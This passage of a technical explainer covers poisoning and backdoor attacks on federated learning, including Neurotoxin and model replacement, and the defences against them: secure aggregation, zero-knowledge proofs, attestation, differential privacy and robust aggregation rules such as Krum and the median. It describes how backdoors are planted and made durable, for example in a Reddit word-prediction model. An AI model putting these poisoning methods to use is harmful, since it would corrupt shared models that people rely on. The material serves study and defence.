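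An attacker can do harm even with a genuine update. In the mimic attack, also described in *SoK*, every malicious node copies the update of one honest node, so that node's data counts several times over at the expense of all the others. The attack matters most when data is uneven across nodes. Filters can't reject the copies for having abnormal values, because the values come from an honest node.

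When *SoK* reran these attacks in 2025 against 17 defences, *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Sum were among the most damaging on handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, Fang and colleagues' attack did better, as did two much cruder methods, which sent random noise or reversed the sign of an honest update. A defence that withstands the most sophisticated attack may therefore still fail against simple ones.

### Why backdoors fade

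Honest training can erase a backdoor by accident when it changes parameters that the backdoor depends on, so a backdoor lasts longest in parameters that honest training rarely changes. In the example of small shifts, once the attacker left, a 5% correction per round would halve the parameter's displacement about every 14 rounds. At 0.5% per round, halving it would take about 138 rounds.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports results that fit this account. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, because early honest updates are large and point in the same direction. Those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last. Backdoors also lasted longer when the trigger was a rare phrase. About 94% of the word-prediction model's parameters represent individual words, and a node changes only those for words in its own data, so fewer honest updates alter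 those for rare words.

A backdoor doesn't necessarily fade steadily. In the image experiment, its success rate dropped after the attack and then rose again as honest training continued, so one clean test result soon after a suspicious round is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in the parameters that honest nodes change little. A small fraction of the parameters accounts for most of the length of the average honest update. The attacker identifies the parameters that changed most in the shared model during the previous round (the top 1%, for instance) and trains the backdoor using only the others. This adds one line of code to the usual backdoor attack.

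The table shows how many rounds the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% after the attacker left. The model was trained to predict the next word in Reddit posts, and the backdoor made it complete a phrase about an ethnic group with an insult. The server limited the length of updates. One malicious node took part in each attack round. Each round had ten nodes in total unless otherwise noted in the table.

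| Experiment | Attack rounds | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Three-word trigger, 100 nodes per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| Three-word trigger, shorter attack | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| The same, with noise added by the server | 40 | 13 | 41 |

Noise shortened the life of the Neurotoxin backdoor more than that of the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise alters every parameter, including those that honest updates change little, which is where Neurotoxin puts the backdoor.

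At the pace of Google's Japanese keyboard model, 154 rounds take about two days. An attacker who leaves well before training ends may therefore gain nothing, even with Neurotoxin, while one who stays until near the end doesn't need a durable attack. An operator with trusted nodes can take advantage of this by continuing to train on them before releasing the model.

In a 2025 rerun of the Neurotoxin attack, Dao and colleagues found that its advantage depends on the malicious nodes sharing one poisoned dataset. When each node has its own, the nodes choose different parameters, some of which honest nodes also use, and the backdoor is easier to erase. They also report that the original Neurotoxin code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data.

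Their results also show that operators should not rely on backdoors to fade. After 300 rounds of attack by 10% of nodes, an ordinary patch trigger under plain averaging kept a success rate above 50% for another 263 rounds on CIFAR10, but for only 48 on handwritten characters. When the server applied only a tenth of the average update, the backdoor took hold slowly but also faded slowly. Applying more of the update sped up both, and Dao and colleagues recommend 40% to 60% as a compromise.

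### What each attack has to know

All these attacks require control of a node's software and a copy of the current shared model, which the server provides. The table lists the further requirements.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | When this is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | The attacker's weight and the server's step size, or several rounds to find a multiplier that works | When the server rarely selects the attacker's nodes |
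| False dataset size | A server that weights nodes by their reported counts | When the server uses equal or capped weights |
| *A Little Is Enough* | The mean and spread of honest updates, estimated from compromised nodes | When few compromised nodes share a round, or their data is unusual |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | The direction of honest training; the server's rule and every honest update make it stronger | The same, and when the operator keeps the rule secret |
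| Min-Max and Min-Sum | The honest updates, or a good estimate of them | When nodes send updates to the server over encrypted links |
| Neurotoxin | The latest change in the shared model | When a node takes part only occasionally and so never sees two successive versions |

The assumption that least often holds is that the attacker can see the honest updates. In the plain federated design, each node sends its update only to the server, so an outsider must steal a key or breach the server to read it. Estimating the honest updates from compromised nodes is more realistic, but it takes several such nodes in the same round. If 1% of a fleet is compromised and the server draws 50 vehicles, two or more compromised ones take part in only about 9% of rounds. The experiments avoided this difficulty by giving the attacker about a fifth of the nodes and including every node in every round. An attacker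 with a single node might still produce a rough estimate from generated data, as in Mozaffari and colleagues' hybrid attack.

The assumption that an attacker can read honest updates is much more plausible in designs without a single central server. In a peer-to-peer system, each vehicle receives its neighbours' parameters directly. A compromised roadside unit can read the individual update of every car it serves, unless secure aggregation hides those updates. Operators of either design should test defences against such an attacker, though a phone keyboard's operator could reasonably consider that case far-fetched.

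## What can be audited, and what privacy protection hides

An auditor checking whether someone has poisoned a model needs evidence such as training examples, updates and records of who sent them. Each design leaves different evidence, and the techniques that protect the nodes' privacy remove some of it.

### What each design lets an auditor inspect

| Design | Training examples | Record of who supplied what | Updates |
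|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | All of them | Complete, if vehicles sign their uploads and the developer keeps the signatures | Nodes send none |
| Encrypted uploads to sealed hardware, as in Google's newest keyboard system | None directly; the program inside can run checks written in advance | Which device uploaded, if the system keeps that record | Nodes send none |
| Plain federated learning | None | Which node sent which update | Every single one |
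| Federated learning with secure aggregation | None | Which nodes took part in the round | Only their sum |
| Layered, with roadside units | None | Which unit sent which result | One combined update per unit |
| Peer-to-peer | None | Each vehicle's own log of its neighbours | Only what a neighbour sent to the vehicle under inspection |

Central training allows the most thorough audit, because engineers can delete suspicious images and retrain without them. In plain federated learning, the operator can store the updates and recalculate one round without a suspect vehicle. It can't recalculate later rounds from the stored updates, because every vehicle would have started those rounds from a different model.

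Storing updates also takes a lot of space. For a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, a round of 6,500 phones produces 26 gigabytes, and 3,000 such rounds produce 78 terabytes. The archive would also be a privacy risk, since a thief could reconstruct some of the training data from it.

In the peer-to-peer design, a compromised vehicle can also send an honest message to one neighbour and a forged one to another. An auditor would notice this only by comparing the logs of several vehicles.

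### Obstacles besides hidden data

Uneven data makes it hard to tell honest updates from malicious ones. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that uneven data weakens both robust aggregation and differential privacy.

Nodes also join and leave, and a phone may take part too rarely for anyone to establish its normal pattern of behaviour. A carmaker that can identify each vehicle can do this more easily.

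Local data may no longer exist when the auditor asks for it. A vehicle overwrites old recordings to free storage, and a privacy policy may require it to delete them after training. The auditor then cannot repeat the training to check that the data produces the update. A cryptographic hash of each image doesn't solve this, because it can only confirm that a surviving image is unchanged. The vehicle could keep an encrypted sample of the data for a month, though this would take up some storage and somewhat reduce privacy.

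Finally, the operator may not have a clean reference set. Many checks compare an update, or the finished model, with examples the operator trusts. The carmaker could send out its own test drivers to collect some, but they would mostly photograph common signs, while backdoors exploit rare inputs and triggers. If it takes the images from the fleet instead, they may already be poisoned.

### How secure aggregation works

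Secure aggregation exists because updates carry traces of the data behind them. In many keyboard models, the parameters changed by an update effectively list the words a user recently typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to explain why a server should never see an individual update. To compute the average, the server needs only the total number of examples and the sum of the updates, each weighted by the number of examples behind it.

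Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) published the full protocol a year later in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. The example below applies it to one parameter and three vehicles with equal weights.

1. The vehicles convert their updates into whole numbers, here hundredths, so +0.04 becomes 4. All arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock wraps round at 12, so 1,004 becomes 4.
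2. Each pair of vehicles agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B agree on 370, A and C on 815, and B and C on 562. In practice the server passes public keys between the vehicles, each pair derives the same secret seed from them, and both vehicles expand the seed into a mask for every parameter.
3. In each pair, one vehicle adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
4. The server adds up what it receives, and the masks cancel.

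| Vehicle | True update | Mask shared with A | Mask shared with B | Mask shared with C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | | +370 | +815 | 189 |
| B | −2 | −370 | | +562 | 190 |
| C | +2 | −815 | −562 | | 625 |
| Sum | +4 | | | | 1,004, which wraps to 4 |

The server learns that the three updates sum to 4. It learns nothing from the individual numbers 189, 190 and 625, because any update could have produced any of them with a different mask.

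The simple version fails if a vehicle drops out. Suppose C loses its connection after step 2. The numbers from A and B sum to 379, although their true updates sum to 2, because they still include C's masks, 815 and 562, which add up to 377 after wrapping. To prepare for this, each vehicle splits its secret key into shares before step 3 and gives one to every other vehicle. A set number of shares, say two, is enough to rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing. The server collects C's shares from A and B, recalculates the masks and subtracts 377.

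But C may only have been slow. If its 625 arrives after the server has rebuilt C's masks, the server can remove them and read C's update. To prevent this, each vehicle also adds a private mask, which it splits into shares as well. The server asks the other vehicles for shares of a vehicle's key if it dropped out, or shares of its private mask if it finished. An honest vehicle never gives the server both kinds of share for the same vehicle. The version that protects against a dishonest server has an extra round in which the vehicles sign the list of those that finished, so the server cannot tell some vehicles that C finished and others that it dropped out.

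Dropouts account for much of the server's computing time. In a simulation with 500 nodes and 100,000 parameters, the server needed 2 seconds of computing when every node finished, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did. In a later version called SecAgg+, each node shares masks with only a limited number of others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's communication and checking from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ nodes. But *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes rebuilding masks as a major bottleneck in both versions when there are many nodes.

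### What the sum hides from a defender

Suppose vehicle A forges an update of +3.94, or 394 in hundredths. It adds the same masks and sends 579 instead of 189. Either number would look random to the server. The sum comes to 394, which is suspiciously high for three vehicles, but the server can't tell which one is responsible. It can only discard the round and try again with other vehicles.

Bonawitz and colleagues propose this for obviously malformed sums. They acknowledge that it would be hard to detect a node that sends slightly wrong values, such as double its real ones. In a round of 500 vehicles, one doubled update changes the sum by about as much as one more honest vehicle would.

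*SAFELearning* (2021) argues that encrypting the updates lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters. A node with tampered software could always do that, but encryption now prevents anyone from inspecting the update it sends. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all compare individual updates, so the server cannot run them when it sees only the sum.

Secure aggregation also defeats some simpler precautions. The server no longer sees how many images each vehicle claims to have, so it cannot ignore an inflated count. Giving every vehicle equal weight does not help by itself, because a malicious one can multiply its update by ten before masking it. A malicious vehicle can also send malformed messages that make the round fail, and Bonawitz and colleagues left identifying the culprit to future work.

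The protection is not all to the attacker's advantage, because it also keeps a compromised roadside unit from reading honest updates.

One compromise is to divide each round's participants into groups and apply secure aggregation within each group. With 1,000 vehicles in 50 groups of 20, the server receives 50 sums and can take their median. But one malicious vehicle can corrupt its whole group's sum. If 1% of vehicles are malicious and the server assigns groups at random, about 18% of the groups will contain at least one. Privacy is also weaker, because each vehicle's update is mixed with only 19 others instead of 999.

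### Proofs about hidden updates

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. A vehicle could use one to show that its masked update stays within a limit on size. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built a system that does this on top of secure aggregation:

1. The server announces the limit.
2. Each vehicle sends a commitment to every number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the server can't see inside, and the vehicle can't change the contents later.
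3. The vehicle attaches a proof that the numbers in the envelopes obey the limit.
4. The server checks the proofs, discards any update whose proof fails, and adds up the rest without opening them.

The limit can apply to each parameter separately or to the length of the whole update. Length is harder to check because the arithmetic wraps round. In the three-vehicle example, a forged value of 100 has a square of 10,000, which wraps to 0, so a huge update could pass as a tiny one. RoFL therefore also makes the vehicle prove that each value is small enough not to wrap. RoFL checks the masks too, because the original protocol protects privacy but doesn't guarantee a correct sum, and a node that uses inconsistent masks can make the result arbitrary.

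These proofs are slow. The table shows the time per round with 48 simulated nodes. An asterisk marks figures that Lycklama and colleagues estimated from shorter measurements.

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | Proof of total length | Spot-checked limit on each parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 131 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR10, small model | 62,000 | 2 s | 280 s | 38 s |
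| CIFAR10, larger model | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,250 s* | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,623 s* | 1,114 s |

For an update of 262,000 parameters, the proof of total length took 157 seconds on a fast cloud machine and 514 seconds on a weak one. The upload grew to 75 megabytes, 72 times its normal size, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each node. At that rate, one machine would need about 36 hours to check a round of 6,500 phones. Google's Japanese keyboard model completed a round about every 18 minutes, so keeping up would take well over 100 machines in parallel, and more for a larger model.

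Spot checks reduce the number of proofs needed. The server waits until the vehicles have sent their commitments, then asks for proofs about a random selection of parameters. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, the probability that $k$ checks miss every violation is at most about $0.995^k$. About 3,700 checks reduce this probability to one in 100 million, whatever the size of the model.

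An attacker who exceeds the limit in a single parameter will probably go undetected. Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attack confined to so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated. Their argument is more convincing for backdoors than for sabotage, since one greatly inflated parameter in a classifier's last layer could make it label every image a stop sign, though the operator would notice that.

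Even a complete proof shows only that the numbers are within the limit. In the RoFL experiments, one malicious node that took part in every round stayed within the limit and still planted backdoors on rare inputs. Their success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 on CIFAR10. The success rate for backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10%. Lycklama and colleagues consider an attacker in every round unlikely in a large system, but a captured drone in a fleet of 20 could take part in every round.

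*EIFFeL* (2021) goes further than RoFL by letting the operator enforce any check it can define on a masked update. With 100 nodes, 10 of them malicious, the system trained a digit-recognition model to the same accuracy as an unpoisoned one, at 2.4 seconds per round. The operator still needs a check that can tell bad updates from unusual ones.

Checks need fewer computing resources if vehicles split each update between two or more servers whose operators do not share what they receive. Lycklama and colleagues rejected this arrangement because people in the industry told them that organisations had struggled to set it up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

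### Attestation, sealed hardware and signed data

Device attestation guards against tampered software. A security chip in the vehicle calculates a hash of the software as it starts and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The server compares the hash with a list of approved versions and refuses updates from vehicles running anything else. If this works, the owner can't forge updates by rewriting the training program.

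Attestation checks a device's software but not its training data, so attested software will still train on images of doctored signs and on labels from a driver who brakes at the wrong signs. It also gives no protection when an attacker inserts malicious code into an official release, because the server will have that release's hash on its approved list.

Sealed hardware on the server, like that in Google's newest keyboard system, can allow updates to be inspected while keeping them private. Vehicles can check which program the hardware is running before they send their updates. That program can compare individual updates, apply a robust aggregation rule and release only the result. This approach requires trusting the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. The auditor also gets only the records that the program was written to keep.

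A camera with its own key can sign each image together with the time and place of recording, which provides evidence closer to the data's source. In central training, the carmaker can check these signatures itself. In a federated fleet, the vehicle's software has to check them, so they are useful only alongside attestation.

| Remedy | What it proves | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
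| Zero-knowledge proof | The hidden update obeys a stated limit | Whether honest training produced it | Computing time and bandwidth |
| Device attestation | The device started approved software | The data, and flaws in the approved software | A security chip in every node |
| Sealed server hardware | Which program handled the updates | Whether that program's checks catch the attack | Trust in the chip's maker |
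| Signed data | Which device recorded an image, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the scene and the label were genuine | Signing hardware in every sensor; loss of anonymity |

A carmaker could combine all four methods. The camera would sign its images, attested software would train only on signed images, the vehicle would prove that its update is within the limit, and sealed hardware would combine the updates. This would stop most forgery, but not the billboard beside the traffic light, because every image of it would be genuine and correctly signed and processed.

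### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one participant. In its usual central form, the server shortens each update to a maximum length $S$, adds the updates up, and adds random noise in proportion to $S$. Let $M$ be the whole training process, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two fleets that differ in one vehicle. For every set $O$ of possible models, the guarantee is

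$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

This also limits poisoning. Let $O$ be the models that misread a certain sign, and suppose that honest training would produce one of them 1% of the time. Ignoring $\delta$, at $\varepsilon = 1$ one malicious vehicle can raise this to at most 2.7%. Each additional vehicle multiplies the limit by $e$, so it is about 20% for three vehicles and exceeds 100% for five, at which point the formula guarantees nothing. The formal guarantee therefore protects against only a few malicious nodes, although the shortened updates and the noise may hinder a larger group in practice.

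The guarantee depends on the updates actually being shortened. Under secure aggregation, the server can't do this, so each vehicle must shorten its own update, and a malicious vehicle can skip the step. Proofs like RoFL's let the server check that each update is within the length limit.

In the local form, each vehicle adds noise before sending anything, so it does not have to trust the server. The average then contains much more noise. If the server adds noise of size $\sigma$ to the sum of $K$ updates, the average contains noise of size $\sigma/K$. If every vehicle adds its own noise of size $\sigma$, the average contains noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, which is ten times as much for 100 vehicles.

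Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested whether attackers can exploit this. They simulated 20 nodes on three small image tasks, with three ways of adding the noise. The malicious nodes trained to increase the model's error. Under plain averaging, two malicious nodes raised the error on handwritten digits from about 5% to 85%, even when they added noise as the rules require.

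That result alone does not show that the noise is responsible, because two forging nodes can also ruin plain averaging without it. The tests with robust rules are more informative. With strong privacy ($\varepsilon = 0.75$), 5% to 10% of nodes could do severe damage under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean in two of the three systems, while less noise made the systems more robust. Noise spreads out the honest updates, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. It also rules out some checks, because the server can't reliably test the accuracy of a heavily randomised update, and in one of the three systems the update's length is meaningless.

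The most damaging attacks on the robust rules assumed that the attacker could intercept every honest node's noisy update. With 15% of nodes malicious, these attacks pushed the error under Multi-Krum above 60% in two systems. In the one comparison reported in full, on pictures of clothing, attacks without that knowledge were much weaker, raising the error under Multi-Krum from 22% to at most 31%. Multi-Krum did worse with uneven data, and two malicious nodes out of 20 could then stop the model from learning.

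A failed run can also be hard to repeat. Each round uses some of a node's privacy allowance, and Wang, Tong and colleagues note that an operator cannot readily ask nodes to rejoin once they have used it all. An attacker who spoils one run may therefore leave the operator without data for the next.

They also cite an earlier study by Naseri and colleagues in which both local and central differential privacy reduced backdoors. The two findings are compatible because noise can weaken a backdoor while making general sabotage easier. Their own settings also show that a system labeled private may guarantee little. For handwritten digits, two of the systems used $\varepsilon = 13$, and $e^{13}$ is about 440,000, so the inequality above would set no practical limit on an attacker.

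### What official texts ask for

Official guidance on training data mostly assumes that the developer can see the data. *AI Data Security*, which CISA published in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends tracking the origin of data, checking hashes, signing changes and using trusted computing infrastructure. A carmaker that trains centrally can do all of this. The guidance also recommends securely deleting data that is no longer needed and using federated learning to protect privacy. Both are sensible, but they leave less for an auditor to examine. The guidance is voluntary and does not explain how to reconcile these measures with the checks it recommends.

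NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is also voluntary, and it sets no standard that an operator could claim to have met. It covers forged updates and describes robust aggregation rules as a defence, but notes that determined attackers can get round them. It says that differential privacy and limits on the size of updates help to some extent but usually reduce accuracy.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of high-risk systems to document how they collected their training data and where it came from. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act's preamble supports training models where the data is held instead of copying it, but adds that the rules on data governance still apply. A provider that uses federated learning therefore has to document data it cannot see. It could do so with collection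 rules, checks that run on each node and statistics that nodes report, though regulators have not yet shown whether they will accept this as enough.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. In the Act, "model poisoning" means tampering with pre-trained components, so a forged update does not quite fit either term. It probably falls under the article's broader requirement that systems resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change their behaviour.

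These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date applies directly to the fleet of cars, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Articles 10 and 15 will affect carmakers only when the EU writes similar requirements into those laws.

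## Choosing a rule for combining updates

A server that can read individual updates can combine them with a robust aggregation rule instead of averaging them. Most such rules work without identifying for certain which updates are bad. Research papers often call these rules "Byzantine-robust", after a computing term for a component that may misbehave in any way.

A round with five vehicles and one parameter is enough to compare the rules. Four honest vehicles send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05, and a fifth sends a forged −10. With equal weights, plain averaging gives

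$$\frac{0.9+1.0+1.1+1.2-10}{5} = -1.16,$$

so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

### The rules

In the formulas below, $K$ vehicles take part in the round, $f$ of them are bad, and vehicle $k$ sends the update $\Delta_k$, a list of $d$ numbers.

*Norm bounding*, or clipping, shortens any update longer than a limit $\tau$ and then averages:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right)\Delta_k.$$

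The length $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for a single parameter is its absolute value. With $\tau = 1.5$, the forged −10 becomes −1.5 and the result is 0.54. The parameter now moves in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter $j$ separately:

$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{median}\{\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{K,j}\}.$$

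In the example it is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the forger had sent −10 million.

The *trimmed mean* also handles each parameter separately. It discards the $c$ highest and $c$ lowest values and averages the remaining set $U_j$:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{K-2c}\sum_{k\in U_j}\Delta_{k,j}.$$

With $c = 1$, the server drops the lowest value, −10, and the highest, 1.2, and averages the rest to get 1.0. It has to set $c$ to at least the number of bad vehicles. If the vehicle that sent 0.9 had sent −10 instead, the trimmed mean with $c = 1$ would be −2.63, while the median would still be 1.0.

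*Krum* compares whole updates and keeps only one. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed it after ruling out a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two forgers can defeat the simpler rule. Suppose they join the four honest vehicles, and one sends −100 while the other sends −19.16, the average of all six values. The update nearest the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server would pick −19.16.

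Krum therefore ignores distant updates. It scores each update by its distance to its $K-f-2$ nearest neighbours, the set $N_k$, and selects the update with the lowest score:

$$s(k) = \sum_{l\in N_k}\lVert\Delta_k-\Delta_l\rVert^2.$$

With five vehicles and one forger, each update is scored against its two nearest neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, while 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05 and −10 scores about 240. Since the two lowest scores are tied, the rule picks the update from the vehicle with the lower identification number, say the one that sent 1.0.

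*Multi-Krum* picks an update with Krum, sets it aside, repeats this until it has $m$ updates, and averages them. With $m = 2$ it picks 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.05. Five vehicles are too few for its guarantee, which requires at least seven vehicles when there is one forger and $m = 2$.

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\Delta = \arg\min_{z}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert z-\Delta_k\rVert.$$

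If the distances were squared, the answer would be the plain average. Without the squares, a very distant update has no more influence than a near one. For a single parameter, the answer is the ordinary median, 1.0. For many parameters there is no direct formula, so the server approaches the answer in several passes. In each pass, it averages the updates, giving less weight to those far from the current estimate.

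*FLTrust*, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the server a small dataset that it trusts. Each round, the server trains on this data to get its own update $\Delta_0$. It then weights each vehicle by how closely its update points in the same direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, and rescales every update to the length of its own:

$$t_k = \max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\bigr),\qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k t_k}\sum_{k} t_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k.$$

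If the server's own update is 1.0, the forged −10 points in the opposite direction and gets no weight. The others all become 1.0, so the result is also 1.0. An example with one parameter can't fully show what this rule does, because updates can only point up or down.

### What slips through, and who is shut out

A forger can also send 0.7, which is not far below the honest values. And an honest vehicle can send an extreme value. Suppose the fifth vehicle is honest and has a night-time camera whose images produce an update of 3.0.

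| Rule | Forged −10 | Forged 0.7 | Honest 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest updates (the goal) | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.44 |
| Plain averaging | −1.16 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Norm bounding, $\tau = 1.5$ | 0.54 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, $c = 1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, $m = 2$ | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
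| FLTrust, server's own update 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The forged 0.7 pulls the plain average down by 0.07 and the median by 0.05, so using the median reduces the shift by less than a third. The median is 1.0 whether the attacker sends −10 or 0.7, so the less conspicuous value shifts it just as much. A shift of 0.05 is small, but an attacker who stays within the normal spread can repeat it in the same direction every round.

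The night-time camera does badly under every rule except plain averaging. The average would have moved the parameter by 1.44, whereas the robust rules move it by only 1.0 to 1.14. If few vehicles drive at night, the shared model will keep misreading signs in the dark, and a test on daytime images won't reveal these errors.

### How many bad nodes, and at what cost

A rule "tolerates" a number of bad nodes if that many cannot push the result arbitrarily far, though they can still do harm within that limit. The cost column gives the order of magnitude of the server's work in each round.

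| Rule | Bad nodes tolerated | Work per round | What the server has to choose or have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Any number, but each can add up to $\tau/K$ to the average | $Kd$ | The limit $\tau$ |
| Median | Fewer than half | $Kd\log K$ | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | Up to $c$, which must be less than half | $Kd\log K$ | An upper limit on bad nodes |
| Krum | $2f+2 < K$, or just under half | $K^2d$ | An upper limit on bad nodes |
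| Multi-Krum | $2f+2 < K-m$ | $K^2d$, or $m$ times that if it recalculates every score | The same, and $m$ |
| Geometric median | Fewer than half | $Kd$ for each pass | The number of passes |
| FLTrust | No fixed share | $Kd$, plus training on the server | Clean, representative data |

In a round of 6,500 phones, Krum takes roughly 6,500 times as much computation as averaging. A data centre could manage that for a small keyboard model. Storage may be a bigger problem, because the median and Krum need all the updates at once, while averaging needs only a running total.

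Multi-Krum also has a cheaper version, which scores the updates once and averages the $m$ best. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether it is as safe. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a bound for a slight variant. The result lies no further from the honest average than the largest distance between two honest updates, multiplied by

$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{K-f}{K-2f}}\right)\cdot\min\left\{1,\frac{K-m}{K-f}\right\}.$$

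If 20 of 100 nodes are bad, this factor is 2.15 when the server keeps one update and 0.54 when it averages 80. Keeping more updates therefore improves the guarantee and also uses more of the honest data.

### Why uneven data limits every rule

Suppose 70% of vehicles send 1.0 and 30% send 3.0. If the 30% are night-time cameras, the right answer is 1.6. If they are forgers, it is 1.0. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any rule that looks only at the numbers has to give the same answer in both. The best compromise is 1.3, which is wrong by 0.3 either way. In general, if a minority with share $\varepsilon$ differs from the rest by a distance $D$, every such rule is wrong by at least

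$$\frac{\varepsilon D}{2}$$

in one of the two cases. A cleverer formula can't get round this, and neither can more vehicles. The server needs further information, such as trusted data or knowledge of which vehicles drive at night.

Rules that handle each parameter separately can also discard what honest devices have learned. Suppose three vehicles have each seen a different rare sign, and each sign affects a different parameter. Their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the median is (0, 0, 0). A model that uses the median therefore learns nothing from these updates, even though no one has attacked.

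Published guarantees contain the same limit, because they measure the possible error in units of the honest spread. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slight variant of Krum. It shows that the squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most

$$6\left(1+\frac{f}{K-2f}\right)$$

times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. With 100 nodes, the factor is 6.75 for 10 bad nodes, 18 for 40, and 78 for 48. Krum still "tolerates" 48, but the guarantee is by then worth very little. If the honest updates lie far apart to begin with, even a factor of 6.75 leaves a lot of room.

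Blanchard and colleagues' original guarantee assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution and that the true gradient is long compared with the noise in honest updates. With 100 nodes, 20 of them bad, the gradient must be more than 36 times as long as an honest update's typical distance from it. Larger batches of data help, since a batch 100 times as large reduces the noise to a tenth. But the gradient shrinks as the model improves, and Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit the noise once the gradient is small.

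Even a combined update close to the honest average can point in the wrong direction. Suppose four honest updates are 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, which average +0.05, and an attacker adds a forged update of −0.1. The average of all five is +0.02, but the median is −0.1. *SoK* describes an attack called inner product manipulation, which exploits this weakness by sending a reversed and scaled copy of the honest total.

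Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how small the error can be when data is even. If each of $K$ nodes holds $h$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of the nodes is bad, then for a simple class of learning problems no method can have an error of a lower order than

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{h}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{hK}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The terms are equal when $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 1% for 10,000 vehicles. Above that share, recruiting more vehicles helps little, and only more data per vehicle reduces the error much. The trimmed mean reaches this rate. The median's bound has an extra term, $1/h$, which matters when nodes hold little data. With 6,500 phones and 20 examples on each, the extra term is 0.05 and the term $1/\sqrt{hK}$ only 0.003.

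These rates leave out the number of parameters, $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with $\sqrt{d}$ if the honest updates satisfy only a weaker condition on their spread. For a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000.

Experiments also show the effect of uneven data. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) ran the 2019 attack on the trimmed mean against 100 nodes, 20 of them malicious, that were learning to recognise handwritten digits. The table shows the error rates.

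| Rule | Moderately uneven, no attack | Moderately uneven, attack | Four digits per node, no attack | Four digits per node, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 5% | 32% | 6% | 13% |
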